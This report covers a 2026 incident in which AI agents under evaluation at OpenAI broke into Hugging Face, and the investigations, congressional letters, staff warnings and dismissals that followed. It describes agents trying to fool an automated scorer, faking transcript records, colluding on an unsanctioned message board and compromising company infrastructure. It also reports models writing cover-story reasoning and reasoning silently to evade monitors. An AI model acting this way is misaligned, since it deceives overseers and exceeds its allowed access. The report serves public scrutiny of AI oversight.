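OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the embarrassing signals from May. But an email telling an executive that monitoring is inadequate is harder to misread than a technical alert. The public learned about the emails only because someone showed them to reporters, eleven weeks after the attack.

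OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to mention them when members of Congress asked about the breach. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members in requesting more information, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). In the letter, which his office published, they asked how OpenAI had monitored the agent during the breach, whether it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default and, if so, why.

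OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, according to his own letter. The Next Web (2026), which dates the reply to 2 September, reports that OpenAI said its engineers were building systems that could shut down AI models automatically.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had referred him to its conference talk, its August report and other published material, but had not released the logs he asked for. He listed the questions he considered unanswered, including these:

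- How many times had OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission during training or evaluation?
- Had anyone or anything disconnected the monitoring systems during earlier tests, as press reports suggested?
- How had OpenAI classified the models under its own safety framework, and were the required safeguards in place before the test?
- Had OpenAI shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any other government agency?

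Casar also complained that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The complaint is a little unfair about the July alert, since OpenAI did pause some evaluations for a few days. But the pause was too short, or the repairs too limited, to prevent what followed.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, pointing out that the August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. They cited the Times for the warnings, so their letter isn't a second source for those, but it does document the omission because Casar had received the reply.

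In August, the lawmakers had asked OpenAI to explain any lack of monitoring during tests, and its executives had given the two employees a reason for not slowing the tests down, though the company may have read the lawmakers' questions narrowly. OpenAI also had a legal motive for silence. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that anyone who sued the company over the attacks would use the Times's headline as the first exhibit.

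Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while", and he requested a full list of such incidents. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, although the two organizations had already published much of the answer.

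### The terms of the outside investigation

METR agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Greenblatt, then still at Redwood, and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days working at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May. It also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. OpenAI said that it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the software repository that day, but checking this claim was outside the investigators' remit.

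They could answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question, and a "yes" would shift some of the blame to the test. The investigators found that the test had contributed. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and these impossible targets pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

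An unreleased model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not use it. They could read what its agents had written and done in July, but could not test whether it would misbehave again in a new situation. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Those are sensible precautions with a dangerous model, but encryption preserves the model, so OpenAI could presumably have restored it for a supervised test.

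### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

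OpenAI and the investigators exchanged drafts for more than three weeks. OpenAI sent its last redactions on 24 August, two days before publication. The investigators also made some changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

On the first page of their report, the outside investigators state that, except where they note it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They had seen the redacted passages, but their statement covers only material that OpenAI had shown them and only conclusions about the seven questions. If OpenAI had redacted a sentence about a similar attack on another company in May, for example, the statement would still be true because the redaction would not affect any conclusion about July, but most readers would want to know about the other attack.

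The investigators also wrote that they had been aware during the work that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They stood by their claims and conclusions. But they said this awareness had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, and readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

### What the investigators added

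OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because a company can protect an answer key fairly easily, while agents trying to deceive the scorer have a reason to tamper with any record it might read.

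The agents did tamper with some transcripts, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. The investigators found that agents had successfully faked the record of an action in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases they found were small experiments. They also estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

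This evidence improved greatly between visits. OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more at their request. During the second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written the ones about the attack. They found only 3 of the 15 agents. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

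For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators could now link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data. They also discovered the successful record-faking. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have been based on a minority of the evidence and would have lacked one of its most worrying findings.

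Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no outright lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. A competitor's model might have been a better choice for checking the work, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

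OpenAI used the outside investigators' findings in its own report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so their work doesn't corroborate OpenAI's account of the signals it missed in May and June. That account is the part of the report most relevant to whether the company was careless.

### How the terms compare with METR's proposal

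The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate incidents of this kind. METR had documented 44 cases across the industry in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wanted companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder described it, with the terms of the August investigation.

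| METR's proposal in July | The investigation in August |
|---|---|
| Researchers can run every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 percent of the agents, but not the main model |
| Researchers get complete transcripts or the means to recreate the incident | They got about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 percent of activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
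| Researchers can interview staff | They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Researchers can search the training data for similar behaviour | Not included |
| For a deeper study, researchers can remove some training data to test its influence | Not included |
| They establish which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they colluded or hid their actions | Included |
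| They examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| They trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Out of scope |
| They judge whether the company's planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| A full investigation may take weeks or months | Six days on site within a four-week period |

The investigators could find out what the agents did in one week of July, but had little opportunity to learn why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way. If the cause is a training method that OpenAI also uses for its commercial models, deactivating the research model won't remove the danger. The investigators were also not asked whether the research model might have helped produce later commercial models, for example by generating their training data.

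METR had acknowledged in July that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report was narrow in this way, and its title calls the investigation "brief". The investigators published it within four weeks, which gave lawmakers facts to use while the breach was still news. This was a reasonable start, but answering the questions that OpenAI left out would require a broader investigation.

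### Whether the report was independent

Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access" were no substitute for releasing the logs publicly. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent and at its discretion, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

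OpenAI had a great deal of control over the investigation, as its critics say. It decided which dates, data and models the investigators could examine, and it can decide whether to invite them again. Greenblatt also had contacts among OpenAI's staff, and the company later dismissed three researchers who had exchanged messages with him.

However, OpenAI twice extended an investigation that could have ended in July. On 3 August the investigators asked for much broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, which would have been enough for a report to be published. Later, after the investigators showed how incomplete their transcripts were, OpenAI collected a far better set and invited them back. A company that only wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to do this, because the additional transcripts made its agents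 look worse.

The investigators also published the limits of their work in detail, and much of Casar's criticism of the scope repeats what they had written. The terms did not prevent them from expressing alarm. One of them called the attack "a major warning shot" in the subtitle of a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

These replies defend the investigators' honesty well, but they don't answer the complaint about control. Readers may know that the investigation stopped at 13 July, but they still don't know what happened on 14 July. The report is credible evidence about how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, because outsiders read the raw records and tested how complete they were. It is very weak evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the investigators were not allowed to assess that.

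OpenAI has since agreed to let METR and other evaluators work inside the company on a longer-term basis. The other weakness of the August arrangement was that OpenAI negotiated the scope after the breach, when it already knew a good deal about what investigators might find. A developer could avoid the suspicion that it chose the scope to exclude embarrassing findings by agreeing, before any incident occurs, to the dates, data and questions that an investigation must cover.

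## Resignations and staff warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Two OpenAI employees privately emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring. Three other researchers complained publicly and resigned in 2026: Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI in February, and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic in September. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a public letter without leaving their jobs. In November, more than two dozen people talked to Axios about the companies' unreleased models.

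### Two resignations on the same day

Sharma and Hitzig both left on Monday 9 February. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered the departures together, although they had little in common apart from the date.

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, so he was well placed to describe any problems with its safeguards. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists Sharma's earlier work, including research on why AI models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

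In his letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons. His criticism of Anthropic was that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not say who applied the pressure or what the company had set aside. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* describes a letter with a good deal of praise for Anthropic, four footnotes and a poem at the end.

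Sharma gave up a senior job, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. But his letter contained no factual claim that Anthropic could confirm or deny, and a thoughtful person leaving a careful company could have written much the same letter.

Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, where she guided safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her resignation in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

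She accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising can help pay for them. But she worried that an advertising business built on what users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs could manipulate those users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presents her distrust of OpenAI's promises about its ads as the centre of her essay. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasts her "real and imminent" complaint with Sharma's vague one.

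Readers had to take little of Hitzig's warning on trust, because anyone could see the ads and most users knew what kind of things they had typed. Her inside knowledge mattered mainly for her prediction that OpenAI would give in to the temptation to use its archive of what users had typed. That prediction is about a specific product, so it can be proved wrong. OpenAI could help outsiders check it by publishing which data its advertising system uses and letting an auditor test the system.

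Her essay is better evidence than Sharma's letter, but it covers a narrower subject, whether OpenAI lets revenue override its users' interests. It offers little evidence about how the company handles dangerous capabilities or agents that escape their tests.

### Coxon's complaint

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, moving to Anthropic earlier in 2026 partly because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

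He made a different criticism of each company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

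Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Many retellings made this sound like an accusation of bad faith. He had found Anthropic's efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

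He was fairly hopeful about such a slowdown. In the longer thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he argued that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement among American companies more feasible. He thought a global agreement would be harder and might require steps with significant downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

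His evidence was mostly what he had heard at work. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He told the Journal that many colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He published no documents and described no safety failure he had seen himself.

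Coxon was in a good position to know how fast the models were improving and how his colleagues talked about it. He did not work on safety, so his account is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's safety methods worked.

His resignation probably cost him a lot of money, though how much depends on the terms of his equity. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and he left about a month before that. He also said he was leaving the AI industry, whereas Leike joined a competitor within two weeks of his complaint in 2024.

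Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). NPR's reporters, Pfeiffer and Huo, received no reply either. Their article, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, also discloses that Anthropic gives NPR money. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

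### What his colleagues confirmed

The first substantial answers to Coxon came from people who worked with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was making an honest effort, but wrote that it did not yet have a "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on course to find one.

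Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted a thread in a personal capacity. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies continue developing them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a safety researcher who moved from Anthropic to METR around this time, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

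Hubinger and Marks did something new by discussing their current employer under their own names, a few weeks before it expected to go public. The people who backed Leike's account in 2024 had done so anonymously.

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate attracted most of the attention, but outsiders can learn more from his remark about the missing plan, because he didn't need access to Anthropic's models to arrive at a number like that. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

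Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacks a plan concerns his own field. As head of alignment science, he would know if the company had one, and Anthropic could embarrass him by publishing it. His statement is therefore strong on access and specificity. It was also awkward to say about an employer that promotes itself as focused on safety.

Hubinger's remark supports only part of what Coxon said. He confirmed that the problem is unsolved and that Anthropic is working on powerful AI anyway. He did not agree that the company was neglecting the problem, and a company can spend heavily on safety research and still have no solution. He was also talking about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so a customer can learn very little from his remark about the danger of the Claude model on sale that week.

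### The hearing in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena.

Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore," a claim that is much easier to verify than his prediction.

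Anthropic had already disclosed the first half of that claim in June, when it said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code. The second half was new, and Coxon gave no figures to support it. An outsider with access to the company's systems could test it by taking a random sample of code changes, seeing how long people spent on each review and counting the serious mistakes they missed. He would be wrong if the reviews turned out to be thorough, whereas none of his statements about extinction can be tested this way.

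Turner testified that he had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon and had sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. He said Hassabis passed the proposal to two policy executives, whom Turner named, "who never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited." The emails and their dates would show whether this is accurate. The four companies at the hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, could not tell the council how large they thought the overall risk was.

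### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Coxon, Hubinger and Leike had all signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, while they worked at Anthropic. The statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It expresses particular concern about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

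According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the workers wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to check that everyone complied, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the letter's signatory list from the first day, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by September. These figures don't show what share of each company's staff signed, or whether those who didn't sign disagreed with the letter, were afraid to sign or never saw it.

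Most signatories risked little by signing the open letter, because leaders at their companies supported it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

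The letter also suits the companies' interests. A rule that slows everyone protects whoever is ahead, and a request for government help shifts some responsibility for slowing down to Washington. Some signatories went further in their comments than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

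The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies share a worry about automated AI research and feel unable to act on it alone. Hundreds of them have direct access and signed by name. The letter provides very little evidence about safety practices inside any one company, because its signatories made no accusations.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in tests. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

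Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a "cover story" chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, outside evaluators and anyone else who relies on a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing could be misled. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

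Axios published replies from both companies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company was prepared to delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. In the published replies, neither company denied that its staff were worried or that its unreleased models were hard to control.

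The two dozen sources make it very likely that the debate is real, but it is harder to say how much they establish about the models. Some sources were outside the companies, and "familiar with the internal debates" can describe someone who ran the tests or someone who only heard about them. The Axios report does not identify a model, test or date for the failures of control, so a company could not refute the claim even if it were exaggerated. Other outlets repeated the story, including IBTimes UK in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, but they relied on Axios and added no second source.

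Representative Greg Casar, who had pressed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Transcripts of the tests would be even more useful than testimony, because a reviewer could compare the models' written reasoning with their actions and would soon know whether the cover stories were common or isolated.

### How far a resignation should move an outsider

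A resignation is evidence of neglect only to the extent that it would be less likely at a careful company. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company neglects safety, meaning that it does much less than its own policies require. Of 100 such companies, the outsider would expect 30 to neglect safety.

If a researcher resigns with a public warning at 60 percent of the neglectful companies and 30 percent of the careful ones, warnings appear at 18 of the 30 neglectful companies and 21 of the 70 careful ones. Of the 39 companies with a warning, 18 neglect safety. The outsider should therefore raise the probability of neglect from 30 percent to 46 percent, still slightly less likely than not.

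Stronger evidence might appear at 80 percent of the neglectful companies and 10 percent of the careful ones, making it eight times as likely at a neglectful company. That would be 24 neglectful companies and 7 careful ones, so on seeing it the outsider should put the probability of neglect at 77 percent.

Multiplying odds gives the same answers. A probability of 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7. Evidence twice as likely under neglect raises the odds to 6 to 7, and evidence eight times as likely would instead raise them to 24 to 7.

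Nobody can measure these ratios for real resignations, so the figures here are rough guesses. The ratio for Sharma's letter is only slightly above one. For Coxon's posts, it might be about two as evidence against Anthropic, because he gave up a lot to write them but also called the company's safety work sincere. Hubinger's reply barely changes that number, since an honest scientist at a careful company might well admit that he has no plan for superintelligence. The ratio is much closer to eight for the OpenAI emails that reporters saw, in which executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule.

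Multiplying the ratios from several people's warnings is correct only if each person would have been just as likely to speak without the others, whether or not the company neglects safety. In that case, two warnings with a ratio of two give a combined ratio of four, and three give eight, so three weak letters would be as convincing as one very strong piece of evidence.

People who work together rarely meet that condition, because they read the same internal messages, react to the same incident and encourage each other. If a first resignation gets everyone talking, a colleague might be 90 percent likely to speak up at a neglectful company and 75 percent likely at a careful one. The second warning would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

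| What the outsider hears | Combined ratio | Chance of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 30% |
| One warning | 2 | 46% |
| A second warning prompted by the first | 2.4 | 51% |
| Two independent warnings | 4 | 63% |
| Three independent warnings | 8 | 77% |

The warnings at Anthropic were closely linked. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and Coxon and Hubinger had signed the same letter in July. Some of the people who talked to Axios in November may have spoken up earlier under their own names. Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations were probably independent, but they concerned different companies and complaints, so one does little to confirm the other.

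People who leave are also unrepresentative of staff as a whole. Unhappy staff are more likely to leave, those with a grievance are more likely to post about it, and journalists prefer the dramatic posts. Some people leaving any large company will give public warnings whatever the company does. If one employee in 1,000 leaves with such a warning each year, a company with 3,000 staff will have three a year.

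The bias can also hide problems. Staff with valuable shares have a reason to stay quiet, and some of the most worried researchers never apply for a job at a frontier developer. This is another reason Hubinger's and Marks's statements are useful, since both had decided to stay. An independent organisation could learn more by surveying all of a company's safety staff anonymously and publishing the response rate. It could also test Marks's claim that concern increases with seniority.

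### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people think such warnings are advertising. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful, and they may ignore the danger. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and much of the industry dismissed the claim. Anthropic made a similar announcement about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies have spent years warning about their technology while their business grew enormously.

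Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in the passage quoted by Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He argued that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, so his departure from the industry is a better answer to the charge, because he no longer has a model to sell.

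The suspicion is more reasonable when the warning comes from a company or its chief executive, and when the speaker is boasting of a capability rather than admitting a failure. "Our model can find flaws that experts missed for decades" could be used to sell the model, unlike "Our agents broke into another company and we didn't notice for days" or Hubinger's admission about the missing plan. A claim that makes good publicity can also be true. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had evidence for its claims about Mythos, since the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

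Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This proves little, since companies list every risk they can think of so that investors can't sue them over an omission. On the day of the Axios report in November, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in premarket trading. If the report caused the fall, the warnings were ineffective as marketing, but a share price can move for many reasons in one morning.

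People who dismiss the warnings can also have interests at stake. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the fears a distraction. Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies, which would buy fewer if they slowed down.

### Reach and public opinion

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's letter. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) warns against treating view counts as a measure of credibility. He cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence for it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. Leike had run the team whose resources he complained about, which makes him the better witness on that subject, but his posts had far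 fewer views than Coxon's.

Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But politicians had also spent the summer reading about AI agents that broke into companies, so his resignation may only have prompted them to say what they already thought.

The effect on the wider public is much harder to see, because the polls Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. A Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64 percent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71 percent opposed one in their own area. Several pollsters dated the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, the same weeks that Sharma and Hitzig resigned. The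 timing is almost certainly a coincidence, since people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having heard of either researcher.

The Quinnipiac poll on mandatory safety standards is closer to the subject, but people can support rules without distrusting the companies. None of these polls can show that a resignation changed anyone's trust in OpenAI or Anthropic. To test that, a pollster would have to ask the same people before and after a resignation how much they believe what AI companies say about safety, then compare those who heard about it with those who didn't.

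## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said they had never given company secrets to anyone outside, and they believed OpenAI had used a pretext to dismiss them. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

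In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) described the jobs they had lost. Korbak had helped trace why OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor, and had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and studied misaligned behaviour in models. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

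### Why they wanted models to reason in words

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write its next piece of text, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. If a problem takes 1,000 consecutive steps and the model can do 100 at a time, it has to write down nine intermediate results before its answer, and people can read all nine. A model that could do 500 steps at a time would have to write down only one.

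The notes can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. A coding agent that can't repair a program might write that it will delete the test the program keeps failing, and a monitor that reads this can stop the agent. If the agent works out the same plan without writing it down, the monitor sees only the deletion.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Korbak and Balesni led before joining OpenAI, acknowledges that this kind of monitoring would miss some misbehaviour. But it describes the method as promising and possibly fragile, and so asks developers to consider how each design decision would affect it. Readable reasoning can also mislead, if Axios's sources are right about the "cover stories".

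Developers have a commercial reason to give up readable reasoning. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, explains that models could be more powerful and cheaper to run if they spelled out less of their reasoning. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may therefore fall behind competitors that don't, which is why Balesni wanted the companies to agree on a limit.

OpenAI's own research has since supported the three researchers' worry. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Base models that predicted text better were also better at reasoning silently, and some architecture changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and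 training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The paper calls its measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. This conclusion is credible partly because it is awkward for OpenAI. The company listed Korbak as a co-author even though it had dismissed him about six weeks earlier.

### The proposal Balesni shared with Greenblatt

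In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer and write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

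A lot depends on exactly what OpenAI authorised, because permission to discuss a proposal may not include permission to send the document or to discuss it on a private messaging app. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni checked with his managers throughout and understood that senior people supported the work. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it gave him permission or what any permission covered.

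The subject also made secrets hard to remove from the draft. Companies have to describe a type of model design to rule it out, and even a careful description may show a rival what OpenAI is considering. Balesni could have honestly believed that his draft contained no secrets while a colleague who designs models disagreed.

### From a news story to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The technique is reportedly "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers several times before it writes the next word. According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

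Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper with Korbak and Balesni. Two days after the article appeared, OpenAI began releasing Astra and said its own ability to monitor the model had "decreased" from the previous one. This confirmed the part of the story that mattered most for safety, but not the details of the design.

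The Journal's account of what happened next relies heavily on the three researchers:

1. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.
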